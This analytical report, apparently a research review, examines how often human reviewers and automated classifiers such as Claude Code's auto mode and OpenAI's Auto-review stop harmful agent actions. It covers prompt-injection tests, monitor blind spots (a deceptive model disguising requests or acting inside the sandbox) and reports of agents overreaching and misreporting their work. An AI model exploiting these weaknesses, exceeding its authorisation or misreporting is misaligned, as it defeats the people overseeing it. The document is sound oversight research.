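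Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds. The repetitions also make the sample look bigger than it is. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to turn out alike, the test is closer to 72 trials than to 720, and zero successes in 72 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

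The developer Simon Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in late August an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a handful of trials. The researcher called the samples small.

In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the current figure may differ.

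Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, and 90.2% across all categories. OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

### Why nobody knows the miss rate in ordinary work

To measure how much harm a reviewer misses, researchers would need a representative sample of the harmful actions that agents attempt in ordinary use. Those are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone would have to examine 50,000 actions carefully to find 50. The testers instead invented cases or collected ones that people had already noticed, which was easier.

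Both methods can give misleading results. Anthropic warns that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic. The 52 cases of overreach came from real sessions, but only ones where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

The classifier's overall miss rate also depends on the mix of harms. In March, it missed real overreach three times as often as synthetic leaks. If nine in ten harmful actions in ordinary work were overreach and the rest were leaks, at those rates it would miss about 16% overall. With the proportions reversed, it would miss about 7%. Anthropic has also moved the classifier to a newer model since March, so the rates for each type of harm are out of date.

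Anthropic's later comparison of flagged sessions uses real work, but it measures how often sessions contained serious harm, not the share of harmful actions that auto mode let through.

### What wrongly blocked actions cost

The 0.4% false rejection rate, or one wrong block in every 250 harmless actions, comes from ordinary work, though only at Anthropic. Each wrong block usually causes little disruption, because the agent gets a refusal, tries something else and carries on. At that rate, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, and the approval prompts that auto mode was supposed to replace would come back. With the first stage alone, it would reach the limit after about 235.

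Avoiding these interruptions lets more harmful actions through. Suppose ten in roughly 10,000 actions are overreach. By the March figures, the second stage would prevent about 810 wrong blocks and let through about one more harmful action. If a wrong block costs $1 in lost time, the second stage is worth having only if the average harmful action costs less than about $780. That may be true of ordinary coding, but it is surely false for an agent with access to a company's main database.

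False rejections also tend to cluster. Only the project folder and its connected online repositories are trusted by default, so the classifier may block every attempt to save a file to the team's cloud storage until someone adds it to the trusted list. Anthropic recommends listing the company's code repositories and main internal services first, which fixes the most common false rejections.

False rejections can be hard to tell from correct ones. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions contained a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful, but some of those blocks may have been wrong. In a sample of requests that users had approved, OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1%. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, some of the remaining 0.9% may have deserved refusal.

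### Where the makers still want a person

Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action. It blocks migrations on live databases by default, but it would allow the one in the DataSync task that Xu and colleagues priced if the user had specifically asked for it. An authorised migration can still corrupt every date in the database, and an engineer who knows the data might notice that in time.

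OpenAI is similarly cautious about Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees. They also say it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

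Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed limit auto mode in much the same way. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

Users can keep such checks and still use auto mode for everything else by writing a rule that always prompts them before a particular kind of command. The classifier can't override this rule. Telling the agent "don't push until I review" is less reliable. The classifier enforces such instructions, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, and the software may drop the message when it condenses a long session.

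## How many harmful actions reviewers stop

People who reviewed commands from Anthropic's agent by hand stopped very few of the dangerous ones, which is partly why Anthropic made auto mode the default. In some other experiments, reviewers stopped more than half of the harmful actions they saw. The reviewers examined different things under different conditions, so a catch rate is useful only with a description of the review task.

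### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic recruited the 1,053 testers for its trial through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the researchers were interested in how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt.

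The testers stopped 13.6% of these 1,053 commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% (937). The classifier allowed only six that a tester had refused. The margin of error on the testers' figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall rate of 13.6% therefore depends on when the dangerous commands appeared, and a developer who answers 200 prompts a day may be closer to 5% for most of the day. However, Anthropic did not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, and part of the drop would reflect which testers got that far rather than a decline in each tester's attention.

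Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the trial can't show how much reviewers differ. Every tester might catch about one such command in seven, or one tester in seven might read carefully and catch nearly all of them while the others catch none. If reviewers differ that much, a company could catch more dangerous commands by choosing its reviewers well, but if they are all alike, it would have to change the job.

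The testers were also not working on their own code or a real project, so they had nothing of their own to lose. One who recognised a destructive command could reasonably have assumed it would do no damage in a test environment. Developers whose own work is at risk have more reason to read commands carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, so the true figure for ordinary work could be higher or lower.

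Anthropic didn't publish the commands or report how often the testers refused harmless ones. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. In that case, they would have been giving the commands some attention, but far too little to protect a valuable database.

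The 89% also applies only to commands that were obviously dangerous. The classifier misses more when the danger depends on what the user meant. In March it caught 83% of the real cases of overreach Anthropic had collected, which is still much closer to 89% than to 13.6%.

### People without software backgrounds supervising an assistant

Human reviewers look much better in Yan's study, also conducted in August 2026. Yan analysed answers from 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven were overreach.

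All participants supervised the same actions, described in the same plain language, but Yan divided the decisions between person and software in three ways:

- 34 participants allowed or denied all 18 actions themselves.
- 44 participants had help from a model, which allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach.
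- 35 participants began by setting a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "never" or "ask".

Participants who decided on every action stopped 142 of 238 overreach actions, or about 60%. Those with help from the model stopped 166 of 308 (about 54%), and those with standing rules stopped 97 of 245 (about 40%). After statistical adjustment, Yan estimated that the share stopped was 20 percentage points lower with standing rules than when participants decided on every action, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32 points.

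People who set rules in advance ended up with less protection because most of their rules only postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which meant the participant could still approve the action when the agent was about to take it. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

Participants who set rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreach actions with "never" rules and let 15 run automatically with "allow" rules. They were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them, or 67%, while participants who decided on every action approved only 40%. If the rule-setters had refused prompts as often as those participants did, their refusals and "never" rules together would have stopped about 61% of overreach, which is no worse than deciding on every action. Setting rules therefore gave weaker protection almost entirely because participants approved a larger share of the actions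 they were prompted about.

Private information is the clearest example, because every action involving it in the scripted day was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked all of these actions without disrupting the trip. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Those who chose "ask" could not have known what the day would involve, and keeping the choice open must have looked prudent. Before the simulated day began, participants had said how an assistant should handle similar cases. But in 24 of the 56 instances where a participant had answered "never" and later received a prompt for the matching overreach action, they approved it.

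Yan could not establish why people with standing rules approved more. Participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so only people who had been less strict about that category saw them. This may have raised the approval rate at the prompts, but it does not explain the 40% overall, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Recruitment does not seem to explain it either. Yan added people to the standing-rule group after random assignment had ended, but the shortfall was still 25 points among those assigned at random. Only 16 of those people had standing rules, however.

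The results for participants who had help from a model are discouraging for companies that plan to have software pick out doubtful actions for a person to review. The model sent participants every case of overreach and only three required actions, yet they still approved nearly half of the overreach. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for testing them.

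Like the Anthropic trial, this was a simulation in which no money moved and no messages went out, and the session took about 11 minutes. Some of the overreach was also close to harmless. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, and participants who decided on every action stopped about 68% of the other overreaching actions. Allowing $12 insurance is not necessarily a mistake, because a traveller may be glad to have it after forgetting to request it.

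### Why 14% and 60% can both be right

The two results differ by 46 percentage points, but the reviewers' tasks also differed, most obviously in how often harmful actions appeared. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions, or 39%, were overreach. In Anthropic's trial, each session had only one dangerous command, so a tester could answer 50 harmless prompts before seeing it. Frequent overreach gives reviewers a reason to keep reading. Harm in ordinary work is much rarer than in either study.

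The prompts also differed greatly in how hard they were to judge. Yan's participants saw actions such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, with the amount and recipient stated, and needed no expertise to notice that nobody had asked for the pass. Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command among others that may have looked much like it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the information on the screen affects reviewers' decisions. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to email the auditor a file. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

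Twenty volunteers used each of four screens. With a short description of the action, they stopped 45% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. With the fourth screen, which gave the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence of the steps, they stopped 76%. This last improvement could be due to chance, because the estimated difference ranged from a clear benefit to a small disadvantage.

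More information also made people slightly more reluctant to approve any request. They refused 8% of harmless requests with the short description and 14% with the most detailed screen. However, refusals of harmful requests rose by 31 points, from 45% to 76%, so most of the gain came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Similar volunteers reviewing similarly difficult requests could therefore have very different catch rates, depending on what they could see.

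Reviewing was also the participants' only task in Yan's study and in Hossain and colleagues' study. Yan told participants their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were there to write software, and each prompt interrupted them. Most developers who use a coding agent are in the same position.

The kinds of harm also differed, but this may have narrowed the gap. People may be tempted to allow a favour they didn't request, while nobody wants a destructive command to run. If Yan had used only actions that everyone would regret, participants might have stopped more than 60% of them.

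Neither Yan nor Anthropic varied these conditions separately, so we can't say how much of the gap each one explains. Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide for a developer who approves shell commands all day, despite the artificial setting. Yan's figure is more relevant to a consumer assistant that asks a few questions a day in plain language, though harmful requests would still be much less common there than in the experiment.

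### Reviewing finished work and web tasks

People who sign off on finished work have more time and can see the whole result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that the automated checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In four more cases, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A reviewer who notices a defect can refuse to release the code, so with these four cases included, the catch rate for sign-off would have been about 45%.

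Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. The share fixed also rose with experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. All of them then learned whether their own code had failed, and they fixed 51% in the second round. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Reviewers at work may not get this kind of feedback for months.

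For agents that browse the web, the evidence is less precise. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype. Even with its several opportunities to intervene, many tasks ended wrong:

- One of nine attempts to put a particular pizza in an online cart failed.
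- Five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers in a file failed.
- Ten of 12 attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes failed.

In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. These failure rates are for the person and the agent together and don't include errors that participants noticed and corrected, so they can't be converted into catch rates.

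When people get involved may affect how often there is a harmful action to catch. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but participants' ability to stop visible problematic actions did not improve as much. In the formula for residual loss, reviewing the plan mainly reduced the agent's expected loss before any actions were caught, and had less effect on the catch rate. A company that measured only the catch rate would miss much of this benefit.

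### Serious harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0 for a reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company, with deleting rows from a live database at 7.

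Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This evidence is valuable because nobody planted the harmful actions and the users had their own work at stake, but it does not establish that auto mode caused the difference.

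The biggest problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 100 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 100. If they flag 1,600 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those contain serious harm. If they flag 4,200 auto mode sessions in total, the share is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The systems might flag auto mode sessions more often because those sessions run longer, for instance, or because a blocked action looks suspicious. Anthropic didn't publish how often each mode's sessions were flagged, or how many sessions it graded.

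The people using each mode may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and Anthropic had launched it with advice to use it in isolated environments. If many users followed that advice, their agents had fewer chances to damage a live system, regardless of the classifier. Users with valuable systems might have preferred to approve each action, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Adventurous users may instead have switched first and given auto mode riskier work, which would bias the comparison the other way.

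Manual sessions can also include actions that no person saw, because users can write rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison is fair for the two modes as people really use them, but the 6.3% is weak evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

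The grading may also have missed some of auto mode's failures. Anthropic's classifier has often mistaken dangerous actions for ones the user had authorised, and the grading model could have made the same mistake.

In the trial, the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. If the two modes differed only in these miss rates, and 6.3% of manual sessions contained serious harm, we would expect about 0.8% of auto mode sessions to contain it. The observed rate was 2.4%, three times as high. Real users may review better than the testers did, the classifier may miss more in real work than in the trial, or the selection of sessions may account for the difference. The production data support the claim that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but they suggest a considerably smaller advantage than the trial did.

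### Double-checking in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have had two nurses verify details such as the patient's identity and the dose before giving certain high-risk drugs. This closely resembles human review of an AI agent's actions before it takes them, because in both cases people check actions that are mostly correct but may be impossible to undo.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared nurses working alone with nurses working in pairs in a simulation, which the patient-safety organisation ECRI describes as the care of an adult with sepsis. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks*, nurses working alone detected a wrong dose 9% of the time, and pairs detected it 33% of the time. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. If two nurses each had an independent 9% chance of noticing the wrong dose, at least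 one would notice it 17% of the time. The pairs did better, perhaps by chance or because talking through the dose helped.

The kind of error greatly affected how often reviewers caught it, as it did among programmers, and so did the instructions. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, also listed by ECRI, a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors in the patient's identity. The nurses detected 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the identifiers.

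Detection rates in other simulations fall within this range or below it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 55% of participants identified an incorrect drug and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the record. The median participant completed only one of the seven steps in the double-check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have intercepted at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses discussed the incorrect step during the check but did not recognise it as wrong.

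*Double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, 2021) reports direct observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Most double-checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what answer to expect. Primed double-checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. A permission prompt may have a similar weakness if it includes the agent's own description of what it is doing.

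A wider review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2020), had similar results. Of the 13 studies it found, three were of high quality, and only one of those three showed fewer errors with double-checking. None of the 13 showed less harm to patients.

Simulations and ward studies partly measure different things. A simulation usually measures what a nurse notices during a check, but on a ward the check may be hurried or may not happen at all. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines*, a model of drug errors in British hospitals, therefore uses one number to cover both the chance that a second nurse carries out the check and the chance that it finds the error, which is close to multiplying reach by catch rate. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) warns that a record of a completed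 check does not prove that two people verified the drug independently, and the same is true of an approval log.

### What engineers assume about human checks

Nuclear and chemical engineers have to estimate how reliable human checks are without waiting for data from accidents. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook of human error rates for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They estimated that a person who checks someone else's routine work misses about one error in ten when working from written materials and one in five without them. They assumed that a second checker misses half of the remaining errors, and they counted no further benefit from a third.

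Chemical plants often use layer of protection analysis, which estimates how likely a fault is to get past each safeguard in turn. Analysts usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will catch at most 90% of faults, and they use that figure only if the operator has a clear alarm, training, a written procedure and enough time to act.

Most of the measured rates for agents are far below 90%. It would be a mistake to use the engineers' figure for permission prompts, because a plant alarm should sound only when something is wrong and a specific response is needed, while a permission prompt appears whenever an agent wants to run a certain kind of command, nearly always a harmless one. If a company assumed that its reviewers missed 10% of dangerous commands and they actually missed 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would underestimate the loss from missed commands by a factor of almost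 nine. The engineers' figures also rely heavily on expert judgement, so they are not a measured standard for judging reviewers of agents.

### Measured catch rates

The following results all come from experiments or simulations in which researchers knew which actions were wrong.

| Design | Prevalence | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: paid testers approve a coding agent's commands | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% overall, about 5% after 50 prompts |
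| Yan: participants decide on every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Yan: a model passes doubtful actions to participants | 7 of 10 prompts | 54% |
| Yan: participants set standing rules | 7 of 18 actions | 40%, including automatic blocks |
| Hossain and colleagues: prompt with a short description | Half of requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues: prompt stating the combined consequence | Half of requests | 76% |
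| *Looks Fine to Me*: programmers review finished code | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% fixed |
| Douglass and colleagues: nurses check for a wrong dose | Planted in a simulated case | 9% alone, 33% in pairs |
| Douglass and colleagues: nurses check for a wrong vial | Planted in a simulated case | 54% alone, 100% in pairs |

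## Why reviewers miss harmful actions and what helps

Reviewers may approve a harmful action because they are tired of reading requests, no longer expect harm, trust the agent, or aren't shown what makes the action harmful. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, clearer requests do little for a reviewer who has stopped reading them, and rest won't help a reviewer spot a danger that the screen leaves out.

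### Repetition dulls attention

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. Permission prompts are especially likely to cause it because they look alike and the right answer is nearly always the same. In a 2010 field experiment cited by Hossain and colleagues, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog out of habit if it resembles boilerplate they already know.

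Software developers describe the same thing happening with agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests looked familiar. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

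When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People probably review less carefully than these figures suggest. They tend to overrate their own attention, and many of the volunteers came through professional contacts and online communities, where people with strong views on agents may be more likely to respond.

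Approval fatigue and the rarity of dangerous prompts could both explain why the catch rate fell among Anthropic's testers. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester had learned that dangerous ones hardly ever appear, which can lower the catch rate even in someone who isn't tired.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Psychologists know this second problem from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

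Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical conditions, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when the researchers made them common. The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

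Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look in the wrong places. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) instead blamed hasty answers, because people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last response.

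Trying harder does not reliably stop people from missing rare targets. People have little voluntary control over this effect, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, although newer experiments suggest that people motivated by the task itself miss fewer rare targets.

Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of an AI agent's harmful requests when the agent is safer. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and its reviewers miss harmful ones at the rates Wolfe found. They miss 350 of 5,000 if half of the requests are harmful, and 30 of 100 if 1% are. Making the agent safer still helps a great deal, but the number of harmful requests that get past reviewers falls only by a factor of about 12, while the total number of harmful requests falls by a factor of 50.

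These exact rates won't carry over to reviewing commands, because reading a command is different from scanning an image. But the effect appears when drivers watch for road hazards as well as when people search X-rays. Harmful requests in ordinary work are also probably rarer than the targets in most of these experiments.

### People defer to a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A permission prompt encourages this bias because it amounts to a recommendation. The agent has already worked on the task and proposes one action, and the reviewer sees the proposal before forming an opinion.

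Most of the measurements come from medicine. In a 2012 systematic review, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

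These drops overstate the harm the bias does, because they compare ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with correct ones, which presumably helped. Radiologists working with no suggestion would be a better baseline. Still, even very experienced specialists whose only task was to examine the images got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A developer approving commands between other tasks has less reason to disagree with an agent, particularly one that is almost always right.

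An explanation from the AI system may not help reviewers. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI model cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. An agent's written explanation for a command could even make review worse if it sounds confident, though this is only a plausible worry so far.

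### A harmless-looking action can complete a harmful sequence

Even an alert and sceptical reviewer will approve a harmful action if the request looks harmless. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a record could contain 47 approvals from a user without any sign of where the approved steps were leading.

Hossain and colleagues describe cumulative authorisation failures, in which each step is allowed but the steps together do something the user has forbidden. In their invoice example, the tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the file breaks the user's instructions only because it comes from raw invoice rows. By contrast, a reviewer can recognise a transfer to a forbidden recipient from the request alone.

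The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen designed to make such failures visible. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement above the buttons describes the pending action together with the relevant earlier steps. In the invoice example, it says that the agent would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw rows. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement and must decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

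A separate monitor produces the statement, without relying on the agent's own description of its work. It records every tool call and its effects, and it tracks which files the agent made from which others. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it:

Sources of new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ … ∪ sources of input k

If the agent copies the invoice rows into a file, renames it and merges it with another, the monitor still treats the result as derived from raw invoice rows. This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything sensitive from it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the monitor's records are incomplete, unknown.

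In the test with 80 volunteers, most of the improvement in the catch rate came from showing people the relevant facts at all. The fairest test of the new screen compares it with a chronological log containing the same facts:

| | Short description | Chronological log | Consent ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
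| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Reported workload | 27.3 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore be no better at stopping harm, though people decided somewhat faster with it. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

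The conditions were also favourable, because harmful requests were common and every consequence statement the volunteers saw was correct. But a real monitor makes mistakes. In a separate check of 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' monitor identified 107, missed seven and classed six as unknown. A reviewer who has come to trust the statements might not check further when one is wrong, which would be another case of automation bias.

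Harmful actions became much less common when the monitor blocked actions without asking a person. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, through 120 malicious scenarios each. Blocking reduced the number of runs with harmful actions from 52 to six for Llama and from 58 to seven for Qwen. Completed harmless tasks fell slightly, from 104 to 100 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen, out of 120 each. But the monitor needs complete records. When some were missing, it detected only 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

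This is a strong argument for letting software block the harmful actions it can recognise. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to people, with a note of what evidence is missing, but have not tested this.

### What people choose to scrutinise

Reviewers read some requests more closely than others. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Fewer said they check which file the request names (31.8%) or focus on the command or title (25.2%).

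These habits are sensible and probably catch some of the worst commands. But the request to email the auditor would pass most of these checks, because it deletes nothing, the user expects it and the file has an ordinary name. Most respondents (61.7%) also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Such statements are poor evidence of what people do when a prompt appears. Yan's participants often approved the kinds of actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

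Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that the same people who click through prompts can be critical when a decision seems worth their time. A plan usually arrives soon after the user describes the task, while they still have their own idea of how to do it. It is in plain language, and rejecting it wastes little work. Users also often want to change plans, so they have good reason to read the next one.

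Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, so the higher rejection rate for plans (39%, compared with 3% for prompts) does not show that reviewing plans catches more harm. The first rate is also per plan and the second per prompt. If a task has one plan and 50 prompts, users would on average reject 0.39 plans and 1.5 prompts, so they would intervene more often through the prompts. To compare the catch rates, researchers would have to plant the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

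### Citigroup's $444 billion order

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trading software asked for approval much as an AI agent does, though it was not one. Two UK regulators later published detailed accounts of the incident. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees their financial soundness.

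According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the value of the order into the field for the number of units. What followed took 14 minutes:

1. At 8:56 a.m., one pop-up listed 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The other 646 were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all without noticing the mistake.
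2. The hard blocks removed $248 billion from the order.
3. A final confirmation showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".
4. The trading system blocked seven more orders and began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small portions. Its controls then suspended another $163 billion.
5. At 9:10 a.m., the trader discovered the error and cancelled the rest. The system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

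The 711 messages were useless as a warning because nobody could be expected to read them. The final confirmation is more troubling because it showed the consequence in a single figure, about 3,400 times what the trader had intended, and still did not stop the order. A clear description of the consequence helps only if the reviewer reads it, and someone who has just dismissed 646 warnings is likely to dismiss the next one too.

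The hard limits worked without anyone's attention, but Citigroup had set them badly. They allowed up to $2 billion of each stock in an order. The mistaken order contained 349 stocks, so it could have reached $698 billion without any stock exceeding its limit. As with the invoice file, checking each part separately could miss a problem with the whole. A limit on the total would have stopped the entire order, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. Citigroup later cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

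The regulators fined the company about £61.6 million in total. One of the FCA's criticisms was that the company let traders override soft warnings without scrolling through them. The case shows that a person can approve an absurd action twice within minutes, and that a simple numerical limit would have prevented the loss. It can't show how often warnings fail, because an order that a trader corrects after a warning rarely leads to an investigation.

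### Remedies that researchers have tested

The obvious way to reduce reviewers' fatigue is to send them fewer requests. If software removes mostly harmless requests, harmful ones also make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter automatically approves 980 of the harmless ones. The reviewer then sees 20 requests, one of them harmful. However, the reviewer never sees harmful requests that the filter approves by mistake.

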